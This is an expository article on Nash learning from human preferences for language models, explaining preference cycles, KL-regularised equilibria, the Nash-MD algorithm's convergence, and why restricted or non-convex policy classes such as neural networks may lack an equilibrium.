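# Nash learning from human preferences with restricted policy classes: existence, approximation and convergence

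## What is Nash learning from preferences, and what is a restricted policy class?

Nash learning from human feedback is a method for fine-tuning a language model on people's comparisons between answers. It treats fine-tuning as a game in which two players each choose a policy, a rule that gives every prompt a probability distribution over answers. Each player's payoff is the share of comparisons its answers win. Training aims at an equilibrium of this game, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

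Most theorems about the method let a policy be any assignment of probabilities to answers. A language model can't represent every such assignment, because a single neural network with a fixed number of parameters has to produce all the probabilities. The policies that the network can represent form a restricted policy class, and a guarantee that holds over all policies may fail within that class.

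### Why one score per answer is not enough

The data are pairwise comparisons. In each one, a person sees a prompt x with two answers, y and y', and picks one. The preference probability P(y ≻ y' | x) is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers y to y'. Because P(y ≻ y' | x) + P(y' ≻ y | x) = 1, any answer compared with itself has a preference probability of 1/2.

The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, compresses these comparisons into one number per answer. A reward model gives each answer a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry model turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

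P(y ≻ y' | x) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Developers choose the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely, then train the policy to produce high-scoring answers. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure.

A single score for each answer cannot express preferences that form a cycle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The table below gives a hypothetical example with three answers to one prompt, where each entry is the probability that people prefer the row's answer to the column's.

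| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| rock | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| paper | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| scissors | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

Under Bradley–Terry, people prefer an answer more than half the time exactly when it has the higher score. Matching the table would therefore require r(paper) > r(rock) > r(scissors) > r(paper), which is impossible. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. The reward model then predicts that each answer in a pair wins half the time, although one of them always wins.

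Average preferences can form a cycle even when each person's preferences are consistent. Zeng and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three answers. The first ranks them y₃, y₁, y₂, the second y₂, y₃, y₁ and the third y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁, so the average preference forms a cycle with a probability of 2/3 at each step.

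### The preference game

Nash learning keeps the preference probabilities as they are and compares whole policies. If prompts come from a distribution ρ, the expected win rate of π against π' is

P(π ≻ π') = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y Σ_y' π(y|x) π'(y'|x) P(y ≻ y' | x).

In the preference game one player picks π and receives P(π ≻ π'), while the other picks π' and receives the remainder, 1 − P(π ≻ π'). An equilibrium policy π* satisfies

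P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every π' in the set of allowed policies.

In rock, paper, scissors, the equilibrium policy gives each answer probability 1/3, and every opponent wins against it exactly half the time. Many papers write the goal as π* ∈ arg max_π min_π' P(π ≻ π'), the policy with the best worst case. This definition agrees with the equilibrium condition, P(π* ≻ π') ≥ 1/2 for every π', over the set of all policies. Over a smaller set, the equilibrium condition is stronger, because the policy with the best worst case may still lose to some rival more than half the time.

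A best response to π is a policy that does best against it, BR(π) ∈ arg max_π' P(π' ≻ π). Exploitability measures how much a best response can take:

exploitability(π) = 1/2 − min_π' P(π ≻ π').

For example, suppose a policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The best response is to always play paper, which wins with probability 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 0 = 0.625. The policy's worst payoff is therefore 0.375, and its exploitability is 0.125. At an equilibrium, exploitability is zero. Some papers report a duality gap instead. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the best payoff any opponent can get against π minus π's worst payoff. In a symmetric game, this is twice the exploitability. Both numbers depend on which opponents are allowed, so a policy can have zero exploitability within a small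 class and still lose badly to a policy outside it.

A best response is a weaker training goal than an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper is the best response to an opponent who always plays rock, but it loses every round to one who always plays scissors. Cai and colleagues criticise the method IPO for this reason, since it optimises win rate against one fixed opponent and so offers no protection against stronger ones.

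The framework predates its use on language models. In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) considered systems such as search engines, which learn more reliably from a user's choice between two rankings than from absolute ratings. Earlier work had mostly assumed a Condorcet winner, a single option that beats every other, but there isn't always one, as rock, paper, scissors shows. Dudík and colleagues proposed a randomised choice that beats or ties every option, called a von Neumann winner. They score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so a tie scores 0 and an expected score s corresponds to a win probability of (s + 1)/2.

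Their definition already restricted the learner to a given set of policies, such as all decision trees of some form. But their von Neumann winner is a probability distribution over that set. The system draws one policy at random and acts on it, so its overall behavior may not match that of any single policy in the set. A developer who wants to release one trained network needs a single policy from the set.

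*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024; preprint 2023) applied the game to language models and gave the approach its name. In one of its examples, three types of people hold preferences that together form a cycle, and one type is slightly rarer than the other two. A policy that maximises a fitted reward always picks a single answer, and a tiny shift in the population can switch it to a different one. The equilibrium stays close to an even three-way split and moves smoothly as the population changes. If the rarer type makes up 30.3% of people and the others 34.8% each, the equilibrium probabilities are also 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8%.

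### Staying near a reference policy

In practice the game has a second ingredient, a penalty for moving away from a fixed starting model, the reference policy π_ref. Munos and colleagues give two reasons for it. The model that predicts human preferences may be more accurate on answers like those the reference policy produces, and developers may need to stay close to a policy they know to be safe. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the distance:

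KL(π, π_ref) = Σ_x ρ(x) Σ_y π(y|x) log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)).

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an answer that π_ref never gives. Against a reference policy that plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability, the policy that always plays rock has a divergence of log 3 ≈ 1.10, while the policy with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has a divergence of only about 0.06.

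The regularised payoff is

P_β(π ≻ π') = P(π ≻ π') − β KL(π, π_ref) + β KL(π', π_ref),

where β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. The opponent's penalty enters with a plus sign, so the two players' payoffs still sum to one and a policy still scores 1/2 against itself. Equilibrium, best response and exploitability keep their definitions, with P_β in place of P.

When every policy is available, the best response now has an explicit formula. For a fixed opponent π, each answer earns its average win probability P(y ≻ π | x), and the standard solution for maximising a reward under a KL penalty gives

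BR(π)(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(P(y ≻ π | x)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Against always-rock, with the uniform reference policy, the best response plays paper with probability 0.51 at β = 1 and 0.993 at β = 0.1. It never gives zero probability to an answer that the reference policy allows. An equilibrium policy is a best response to itself, so it has the same form. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this solution with the quantal response equilibrium, an older concept from economics for players who choose better options more often but not always. Over the full policy space exactly one such equilibrium exists.

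### Four kinds of policy class

Restricting which policies the players may use can create a cycle. In an example from Munos and colleagues, the answers are the numbers 1 to 9, and people always prefer the larger number. One policy picks evenly among 2, 4 and 9, another among 1, 6 and 8, and a third among 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. A player free to use any policy would always answer 9, but if only these three are allowed, each loses to another, as in rock, paper, scissors.

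The widest class is the full policy space. For each prompt x, a policy may be any list of non-negative numbers π(y|x) with Σ_y π(y|x) = 1, so each probability is in effect its own parameter. A table of these probabilities would be impractically large for language. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens (the words and word fragments from which a model builds text), each prompt has about 10⁵¹ possible ten-token answers.

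A tabular softmax policy also keeps one number per prompt and answer, but the number is a score θ(x, y) of any size:

π_θ(y|x) = exp θ(x, y) / Σ_y' exp θ(x, y').

In *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) call this class complete, with the qualification that a policy that always gives the same answer requires infinite scores. No finite scores make a policy always choose paper, but a score for paper 5.3 higher than the other two makes it choose paper 99% of the time. If the reference policy gives every answer a positive probability, so does the equilibrium of the regularised game, and the class can therefore represent it.

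Log-linear policies replace the table with a fixed list of features. Each prompt and answer has a feature vector φ(x, y), chosen in advance, and training adjusts only the weights θ:

π_θ(y|x) = exp(θ·φ(x, y)) / Σ_y' exp(θ·φ(x, y')).

Two answers with the same features have equal probabilities whatever the weights. Other constraints are less obvious. For example, if rock, paper and scissors have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, every policy in the class satisfies π(paper)² = π(rock) π(scissors), so paper's probability can never exceed 1/3. The class contains the uniform equilibrium (at θ = 0) but not the good replies to rock. Against always-rock, the best policy in the class plays rock two times in three and wins only 57.7% of the time.

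Language models belong to the neural class. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the step from table to network as swapping the stored score θ(x, y) for the output of a function f_θ(x, y). A language model applies the idea one token at a time:

π_θ(y|x) = Π_j π_θ(y_j | x, y_<j), with π_θ(v | x, y_<j) = exp(w_v·h_j) / Σ_u exp(w_u·h_j).

Here y_<j stands for the tokens already written, h_j is a vector of D numbers that the network computes from them and the prompt, and w_v is a learned vector for token v. If training changed only the vectors w_v, the next-token policy would be log-linear with h_j as its features. Training the whole network also changes the features, so the neural class need not be smaller than a given log-linear one, though it is harder to describe.

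D is usually far smaller than the vocabulary, so the output layer cannot represent every distribution over tokens, a standard conclusion stated in *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026). A matrix of token scores with one row per context has rank at most D, which is 2,560 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026).

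This limit, the softmax bottleneck, is probably not the most important one. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that D = 2 is already enough to give the most likely next token its correct probability, to any precision, whatever the vocabulary size. *Tracing LLM Behavior* reports that matrices of rank 2,560 can approximate the next-token distributions measured in real text well, and better than the trained model does. The bottleneck also applies to single tokens, whereas the preference game is about whole answers. A more basic restriction is that the network uses the same parameters for every prompt. An update that improves the answer to one question also shifts the probabilities on others, and a few billion parameters cannot set 10⁵¹ probabilities independently. No equation as simple as the one above for the probability of paper describes which policies a given network can reach.

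Developers often shrink the class further by freezing the network and training a small adapter. In the common low-rank version, a weight matrix W₀ becomes W₀ + BA, where B and A are thin matrices of rank at most r. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Setting BA to zero recovers the starting model, so the class always contains the reference policy. It may exclude policies that would need a higher-rank change to the weights.

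A restriction can also change which policy is best, and it can make expected reward and win rate favor different policies even when the preferences contain no cycle. Munos and colleagues construct three answers whose preferences fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, with scores 0, log 9 and log 2. Over all policies, always giving the second answer is best by both standards. Then they require the first answer to be exactly twice as likely as the second. The policy with probabilities (2/3, 1/3, 0) now has the highest expected reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always giving the third answer. But always giving the third answer narrowly beats that policy, with probability 50/99, and also beats every other allowed policy.

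### Linear in probabilities, not in parameters

The win rate P(π ≻ π') is linear in π, and this property separates the theory of all policies from the theory of networks. It is linear because each probability π(y|x) appears once in its formula, multiplied by terms that do not depend on π. If a policy's probabilities are the average of those of π₁ and π₂, its win rate against any opponent is therefore the average of theirs. The win rate is also linear in π', and subtracting the KL penalty makes the payoff concave in a player's own policy. Munos and colleagues prove their existence and uniqueness result from these facts.

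None of this carries over to the parameters θ. Suppose a policy plays paper with probability σ(θ) and rock otherwise, against an opponent who always plays rock. Its win rate is 1/2 + σ(θ)/2, which is neither concave nor convex in θ. The win rate is 0.75 at θ = 0 and 0.99 at θ = 4, and at the midpoint θ = 2 it is 0.94, above the average of 0.87, so it is not convex. It is 0.51 at θ = −4 and 0.75 at θ = 0, and at the midpoint θ = −2 it is 0.56, below the average of 0.63, so it is not concave.

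When a model generates answers token by token, the win rate is not linear even in a complete table of next-token probabilities, because the probability of an answer is a product of them. More generally, Agarwal and colleagues prove that in sequential decision problems the expected reward can fail to be concave both in a table of action probabilities and in softmax scores. A separate difficulty is that the average of two policies in a class may lie outside it.

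Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, name non-convexity in θ as the main obstacle to analysing networks, and state that without further assumptions training is not guaranteed to reach the best solution. Zeng and colleagues write Nash learning as a minimum over one set of network parameters and a maximum over another, and refer to the unique Nash equilibrium of that objective, but the uniqueness theorem behind this claim concerns policies with freely chosen probabilities.

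## What is guaranteed when every policy is allowed?

When players can choose any policy, the preference game always has an equilibrium, and a KL penalty of any strength makes it unique. Both results depend on the convexity of the policy set and the payoff.

### Existence and uniqueness

Suppose there are finitely many prompts and answers, every prompt has positive probability, and π_ref gives every answer positive probability. Let v be the best worst-case payoff a player can secure:

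v = max_π min_π' P_β(π ≻ π').

If v = 1/2, the policy that guarantees this value scores at least 1/2 against every opponent, so it is an equilibrium. The proof that v = 1/2 takes four steps.

1. The set of policies is convex and compact. Convex means that the average of two policies is again a policy. Compact means that the set is closed and bounded, so some policy actually attains each maximum and minimum.
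2. The payoff is continuous and, as explained earlier, concave in a player's own policy π. Because the two payoffs sum to one, it is also convex in π'.
3. Under these conditions the minimax theorem, which von Neumann proved in 1928 and Sion generalised in 1958, allows the maximum and minimum to change places: v = min_π' max_π P_β(π ≻ π').
4. The two players' payoffs sum to one, so the right-hand side equals 1 − max_π' min_π P_β(π' ≻ π), which is 1 − v. Hence v = 1 − v, and v = 1/2.

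Steps 1 and 2 use convexity, and step 3 depends on both. Without convexity, the argument shows only that v ≤ 1/2. For example, v is 0 in rock, paper, scissors when mixing is not allowed, because every answer loses to another.

The proof of uniqueness also uses convexity. Suppose π₁ and π₂ are two different equilibria of the regularised game. Each scores at least 1/2 against the other, and the scores sum to one, so both score exactly 1/2. Their average is also a policy because the set is convex. Since π₁ and π₂ each score 1/2 against π₂ and the KL divergence is strictly convex, their average scores strictly more than 1/2 against π₂. But no policy scores more than 1/2 against an equilibrium, so the two equilibria cannot differ. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness using a 1965 theorem of Rosen, with a calculation in which all the win rates cancel and only KL terms remain.

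At β = 0 the strictness disappears, so the equilibrium may not be unique. For example, if people are indifferent between all answers, every policy is an equilibrium. But such cases require exact coincidences in preferences, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the unregularised equilibrium is also unique for generic preferences.

### The equation the equilibrium solves

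Since an equilibrium policy π* is a best response to itself, the earlier best-response formula becomes a fixed-point equation. For a single prompt, with x dropped from the notation, it reads

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π*)/β) / Z.

To derive it, write π̂(y) for the right-hand side. Taking logarithms gives P(y ≻ π*) = β log(π̂(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into what a player maximises against π*, Σ_y π(y) P(y ≻ π*) − β KL(π, π_ref), turns it into

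β log Z − β KL(π, π̂).

The divergence is positive unless π = π̂, so π̂ is the one best response to π* and must be π* itself.

The unknown policy appears on both sides of this equation, so it has to be solved for. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* writes the equation in terms of softmax scores, where an answer's equilibrium score is its reference score plus 1/β times its win rate. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the odds between two answers can differ from their reference value by a factor of at most e^(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1.

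The same substitution shows what a deviation costs. For every policy π,

P_β(π ≻ π*) = 1/2 − β KL(π, π*).

For example, if the reference policy plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the equilibrium probabilities of rock, paper and scissors at β = 1 are 0.487, 0.286 and 0.227, which are close to the reference. At β = 0.1 they are 0.350, 0.366 and 0.284. Paper becomes the most likely answer because the reference still pulls both players towards rock, and paper beats rock.

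With many prompts, the equation holds for each one separately. The payoff is a sum over prompts, weighted by ρ(x), and the term for a given prompt involves only the two players' answers to that prompt. If a player could gain on one prompt, it could change only its answers there and gain overall. An equilibrium of the whole game must therefore be an equilibrium on each prompt, and the converse follows by summing over prompts. The equilibrium answers do not depend on the weights ρ(x), as long as every prompt has positive probability. For example, making medical questions ten times as common does not change the equilibrium answers to any prompt. This argument requires being able to change the answers to one prompt without affecting the others, which a network with shared parameters generally cannot do.

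### Which answers the equilibrium selects

The earlier example from Munos and colleagues, with three answers and three types of people, can be solved by hand. Type 1 always prefers y₂ to y₁, type 2 always prefers y₁ to y₃, and type 3 always prefers y₃ to y₂. On every other pair each type is indifferent and picks either answer half the time. Type 1 makes up 1/3 − ε of the population and the other types 1/3 + ε/2 each. Averaging over people gives

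P(y₂ ≻ y₁) = 2/3 − ε/2, P(y₁ ≻ y₃) = 2/3 + ε/4, P(y₃ ≻ y₂) = 2/3 + ε/4.

For small ε this is a cycle, so with no penalty the equilibrium uses all three answers. Each must then win exactly half the time against the equilibrium, since otherwise a player would shift probability towards the better ones. For y₁, what it gains against y₃ has to offset what it loses against y₂:

π(y₃)(1/6 + ε/4) = π(y₂)(1/6 − ε/2).

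The matching condition for y₂ is π(y₁)(1/6 − ε/2) = π(y₃)(1/6 + ε/4), so π(y₁) = π(y₂). Because the probabilities sum to one, the solution is π(y₁) = π(y₂) = 1/3 + ε/2 and π(y₃) = 1/3 − ε.

Reward maximisation, by contrast, picks a single answer. Halpern and colleagues explain that when each answer has its own free score, fitting a Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by average win rate against the answers in the data, a rule known in voting theory as the Borda count. If all three answers appear equally often, and a comparison of an answer with itself counts as a tie, the averages are 1/2 + ε/4 for y₁, 1/2 − ε/4 for y₂ and 1/2 for y₃. With ε = 0.03, y₁ leads y₃ by only 0.75 percentage points, but reward maximisation without a penalty still chooses y₁ every time.

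Munos and colleagues prove that when a Bradley–Terry model cannot fit the preferences exactly, the fitted rewards depend on the policy that produced the data. Suppose ε = 0 and the data contain y₁ twice as often as each of the others. Then y₂ gets the highest reward because it beats the most frequent answer, while the equilibrium remains an even split. A KL penalty makes the two methods differ less, since reward training then mixes answers too. With ε = 0.03, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, reward training gives the three answers about 44%, 24% and 32%.

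Without the penalty, the equilibrium for one prompt is a maximal lottery, which voting theorists have studied since the 1960s. Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) make this connection in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* and recommend maximal lotteries for language models. When the list of answers is short enough to write down, linear programming finds the lottery in polynomial time.

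If some answer beats every other, the equilibrium always gives that answer. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) assume that no two answers tie exactly and prove both this and its converse, that an equilibrium can always give the same answer only if that answer beats all others. In one of their examples, three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them with probabilities 0.53, 0.52 and 0.51, so the equilibrium always gives the fourth. They also show that when a fixed number of people draw their rankings at random from a common model, the chance that one answer beats all others goes to zero as the number of answers grows. Rankings of real answers are not random in this way, so the result is weak evidence about how often a language model's equilibrium would mix several answers.

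When no answer beats all others, the natural generalisation is the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of answers whose members each beat everything outside it. The unregularised equilibrium gives only answers from this set, a property called Smith consistency. Suppose an equilibrium policy π sometimes answers from outside the set. If π never answers from inside it, any member of the set beats π, which contradicts equilibrium. Otherwise, an opponent can copy π but redraw until its answer falls inside the set. This opponent wins half the time on average when π's answer is inside, because both answers then follow the same distribution, and more than half the time when π's answer is outside. The opponent therefore beats π overall, which again contradicts equilibrium. The proof requires the modified copy of π to be an allowed policy, as it always is in the full space.

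Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask how much the payoff can change before Smith consistency fails. They replace each preference probability t by Ψ(t), where Ψ is continuous at 1/2. Smith consistency holds exactly when Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2. A learned preference model can therefore be badly wrong about the size of a majority without breaking Smith consistency. But the probabilities it gives for the two orders of a pair of answers must sum to one, and Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use do not enforce this.

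With a KL penalty, Smith consistency holds only approximately, because the equilibrium policy keeps some probability on every answer the reference policy gives. For example, if 51% of people prefer the first of two answers, the equilibrium policy always gives that answer when there is no penalty, but only 52.5% of the time with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1.

Some researchers would want neither outcome. Under a Bradley–Terry model, the preference-matching policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y)), here 51% and 49%. Shi and colleagues consider games whose payoff depends smoothly on the ratio of two answers' target probabilities and is constant when an answer meets itself. They prove that no such payoff, if fixed in advance for any number of answers, can produce every possible target as the unique equilibrium. Under Bradley–Terry, this rules out every smooth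 transformation of the preference probabilities. A payoff that depends on the number of answers would work, but for a language model that number is enormous and usually unknown. The theorem concerns games without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the equilibrium also depends on π_ref and β, so a match such as the rough one above would depend on tuning.

The equilibrium does better on average utility. Halpern and colleagues report a bound for people whose choices follow Bradley–Terry with individual utilities between 0 and 1, where k measures how sharply choices respond to utility differences. In the worst case, the best policy's average utility is about k/2 times that of the equilibrium when k is large, and no rule that uses one comparison per person can improve on this. For unpenalised reward maximisation, the worst-case ratio is at least about k. The bound also holds for the regularised game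 if the equilibrium is compared only with policies that are no further from π_ref than it is.

Two weaknesses remain. First, Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates of an answer can shift the equilibrium no matter how similar they are, although exact duplicates leave the answer's total probability unchanged. This matters because language models produce many paraphrases. Second, the equilibrium depends only on average win rates. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* stresses that a policy that occasionally gives a disastrous answer therefore counts the same as a steadier one with an equal win rate.

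### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues propose an algorithm, Nash-MD, to find the fixed-point equation's one solution. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that take gradient steps while measuring distance with a divergence such as KL. Nash-MD keeps a table of probabilities π_t and repeats the following steps with step size η_t.

1. Form a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference policy, π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−η_tβ) π_ref(y)^(η_tβ). This moves the current policy part of the way back towards π_ref.
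2. Compute each answer's win rate against the mixture, P(y ≻ π̃_t).
3. Raise the probability of answers that win often: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η_t P(y ≻ π̃_t)). Over all policies, this is the exact maximiser of η_t P(π ≻ π̃_t) − KL(π, π̃_t).

In the rock, paper, scissors example with β = 1 and reference policy (1/2, 1/4, 1/4), the step sizes in the theorem below give the policy (0.498, 0.282, 0.220) after one round and (0.495, 0.284, 0.221) after two. The equilibrium is (0.487, 0.286, 0.227).

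The convergence proof tracks KL(π*, π_t), the divergence of the current policy from the equilibrium. A property of geometric mixtures gives

KL(π*, π̃_t) ≤ (1 − η_tβ) KL(π*, π_t) + η_tβ [KL(π*, π_ref) − KL(π̃_t, π_ref)],

and a standard bound for the mirror-descent step gives

KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*, π̃_t) + η_t [1/2 − P(π* ≻ π̃_t)] + 2η_t².

When the two are added, the terms in square brackets combine into η_t [1/2 − P_β(π* ≻ π̃_t)]. This is never positive, because π* scores at least 1/2 against any policy, including the mixture. What remains is

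KL(π*, π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − η_tβ) KL(π*, π_t) + 2η_t².

Each round shrinks the distance by a factor and adds a small error. With a constant step size η the bound levels off at 2η/β, so the steps have to shrink for it to reach zero. Choosing η_t = 2/(β(t+2)) gives the theorem:

KL(π*, π_T) ≤ 8 / (β²(T+1)).

The bound contains neither the number of answers nor the smallest probability in π_ref. Munos and colleagues contrast this with a related mirror-descent method whose guaranteed speed depends on that smallest probability, which is close to zero for long texts.

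The dependence on β is less favourable. At β = 0.1 the bound is 800/(T+1), so guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 80,000 rounds. A divergence of 0.01 means that the probability of any set of answers is within about 0.07 of its equilibrium value. At this β, the bound is not useful for the first 160 rounds or so, because the reference policy already has a divergence of at most 1/(2β) = 5 from the equilibrium. (Against π*, switching from the reference policy to π* raises the win rate by at most 1/2, so the penalty on π* cannot exceed 1/2.) These are worst-case figures, and convergence is much faster in the rock, paper, scissors example.

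### The average policy and the final policy

Nash-MD guarantees that the final policy approaches the equilibrium. Many older methods for solving games guarantee this only for the average of all the policies seen in training. For example, suppose that in rock-paper-scissors each new policy is a best response to the one before, with no penalty. Starting from rock, training cycles through paper, scissors and rock forever, and each policy loses every game against the next. But after every third round, the average policy is exactly the equilibrium, which plays each move one third of the time.

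The general argument uses the linearity of the win rate. Let π̄ be the average of π₁, …, π_T. For any opponent π',

P(π' ≻ π̄) = (1/T) Σ_t P(π' ≻ π_t).

If no fixed opponent would have done much better than 1/2 on average against the policies seen in training, then no opponent does much better than 1/2 against their average, π̄. No-regret methods ensure this, and for standard online mirror descent the excess over 1/2 shrinks like 1/√T. The argument does not constrain the final policy π_T, which may keep circling the equilibrium.

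When the policy is a table of probabilities, a running average of those probabilities gives π̄. Averaging the parameters of networks does not average their probabilities, so the direct way to play π̄ is to store every past model and pick one at random to answer. A model with 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand of them take 14 terabytes. Fictitious play, a classic method, also needs the stored models during training, because each new policy trains against the mixture of all earlier ones. Nash-MD needs only the current policy and π_ref. Munos and colleagues turn it into a policy-gradient method for networks, but the theorem does not apply to that version.

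### Faster convergence when preferences are nearly a ranking

The bound for Nash-MD is the same whether preferences form a strong cycle or almost a straight ranking. In *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, Koriyama and Liang (2026) prove a convergence rate that accounts for this difference, for another mirror-descent algorithm. They use a quantity D, the largest error over all pairs of answers when a difference of scores f(y) − f(y') approximates P(y ≻ y') − 1/2, with f chosen to minimise that error. If D = 0, the game adds nothing to reward learning, and the equilibrium is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(f(y)/β).

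In each round of their algorithm, an opponent first plays its best response to the current policy. The learner then chooses the policy that does best against this opponent after two penalties, the usual one for distance from π_ref and another, with weight β/η, for distance from its own previous policy. Starting from π_ref, for any η up to (β/D)²,

KL(π*, π_t) ≤ (1 + η)^(−t) KL(π*, π_ref).

The divergence falls by a constant factor each round, rather than like 1/T. In rock, paper, scissors, D is 1/2, the largest value possible. At β = 0.1 this allows η = 0.04, and cutting the bound a hundredfold takes 118 rounds. For three answers that fit Bradley–Terry with scores 0, 0.5 and 1, the win rates are nearly differences of scores and D is about 0.005. At the same β, each round then cuts the bound by a factor of about 470. Koriyama and Liang note that earlier guarantees of this kind, including one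 by Tiapkin and colleagues, depend on the largest preference margin instead of D. That margin is 0.23 in this example, and using it would give a factor of only 1.19 per round. When D is smaller than β, the algorithm converges even without the second penalty.

A developer has to know D to choose the η that gives the fast rate. Koriyama and Liang show that D is at most the largest value of |M(y, y') + M(y', y'') + M(y'', y)| over all triples of answers, and at least one third of that value, where M is the preference probability minus 1/2. This maximum is easy to compute for a short list of answers, but nobody can check every triple of texts a language model could write. A sample of triples gives only a lower bound on the maximum, and using it to set η could make η too large for the guarantee to apply.

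## Does an equilibrium still exist when policies come from a limited class?

An equilibrium still exists if the class is convex and compact. Networks of a fixed size generally don't form a convex class. A non-convex class can lack an equilibrium even if it is compact and its policies vary smoothly with the parameters, and adding a KL penalty does not always restore one. But if a class contains the regularised equilibrium of the full policy space, that policy is also the only equilibrium within the class.

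### Convex classes

The four-step existence proof works for any convex and compact set of policies, because no step requires every policy to be available. Such a set therefore contains a restricted equilibrium, meaning an equilibrium among the policies in the set. The uniqueness proof also applies to such sets, so there is exactly one restricted equilibrium when β > 0.

For example, suppose both players must play rock at least half the time. The average of two such policies also plays rock at least half the time, so the class is convex. With no penalty, both players in equilibrium play rock half the time and paper the other half. Paper is the best choice for the other half because the opponent must play rock so often. Scissors would beat the opponent's paper but lose to its rock equally often.

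Some papers avoid this question. In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) assume "a convex and compact policy class". They define the solution as a probability distribution over policies, then use convexity to replace that distribution with a single policy that has the same average answer probabilities. Tiapkin and colleagues train parametrised policies but define the equilibrium and exploitability over all policies.

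### Why networks do not form a convex class

Suppose two networks represent the policies π₁ and π₂. Their equal average answers with π₁ half the time and with π₂ the other half. To produce the same answers one token at a time, a single network must give the next token v the probability

π̄(v | x, y_<j) = w₁ π₁(v | x, y_<j) + w₂ π₂(v | x, y_<j).

The weights sum to one, and each w_i is proportional to π_i(y_<j | x), the probability π_i assigns to the text so far. The single network therefore has to reproduce both original policies and track which one is more likely to have produced that text. A network of the same size may not have the capacity for this.

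*A Limited-Capacity Minimax Theorem for Non-Convex Games* (Gidel, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2021) identifies this as the reason that the classical minimax theorem does not cover games between networks. In the games it studies, as in the preference game, the payoff is concave in a player's own function or distribution, so it is the restricted class, not the payoff, that prevents the theorem from applying.

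The average of two log-linear policies can fall outside the policy class. In the earlier example, rock, paper and scissors have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, so every policy in the class satisfies π(paper)² = π(rock) π(scissors). The weights θ = log 2 and θ = −log 2 give the policies (1/7, 2/7, 4/7) and (4/7, 2/7, 1/7). Their average is (5/14, 4/14, 5/14), which does not satisfy the equation because the left side is 16/196 and the right side is 25/196.

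The geometric average of the two policies, found by multiplying their probabilities, taking square roots and rescaling, is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which is in the class at θ = 0. In general, a geometric mixture of two log-linear policies with weights a and 1 − a has parameters aθ₁ + (1 − a)θ₂, so log-linear classes are closed under geometric mixing. The existence proof cannot use this closure, because the win rate is linear only along arithmetic averages. Against always-rock, the two policies win 36% and 57% of the time. Their arithmetic average wins 46%, midway between them, but their geometric average wins 50%.

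### A circle of policies with no equilibrium

A class that is not convex may have no equilibrium at all. In rock, paper, scissors, consider the policies

π_θ = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) + r√(2/3) (cos θ, cos(θ − 2π/3), cos(θ − 4π/3)),

where the angle θ is the only parameter and r is fixed. They form a circle of radius r around the uniform policy. With r = 0.4 all the probabilities are positive. The policy at θ = 0 is (0.66, 0.17, 0.17), mostly rock, and a third of a turn further on is a policy that plays mostly paper.

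Substituting two of these policies into the win-rate formula gives

P(π_θ ≻ π_θ') = 1/2 + (√3/2) r² sin(θ − θ').

The sine is largest when π_θ is a quarter turn ahead of its opponent. At r = 0.4 the second term is then 0.139, so every policy on the circle wins only about 36% of the time against the one a quarter turn ahead, and no restricted equilibrium exists. The class is compact and its policies vary smoothly with θ, so convexity is the only missing condition. The full-space equilibrium is the uniform policy, which is at the centre of the circle and therefore outside the class. Gradient training would keep moving around the circle.

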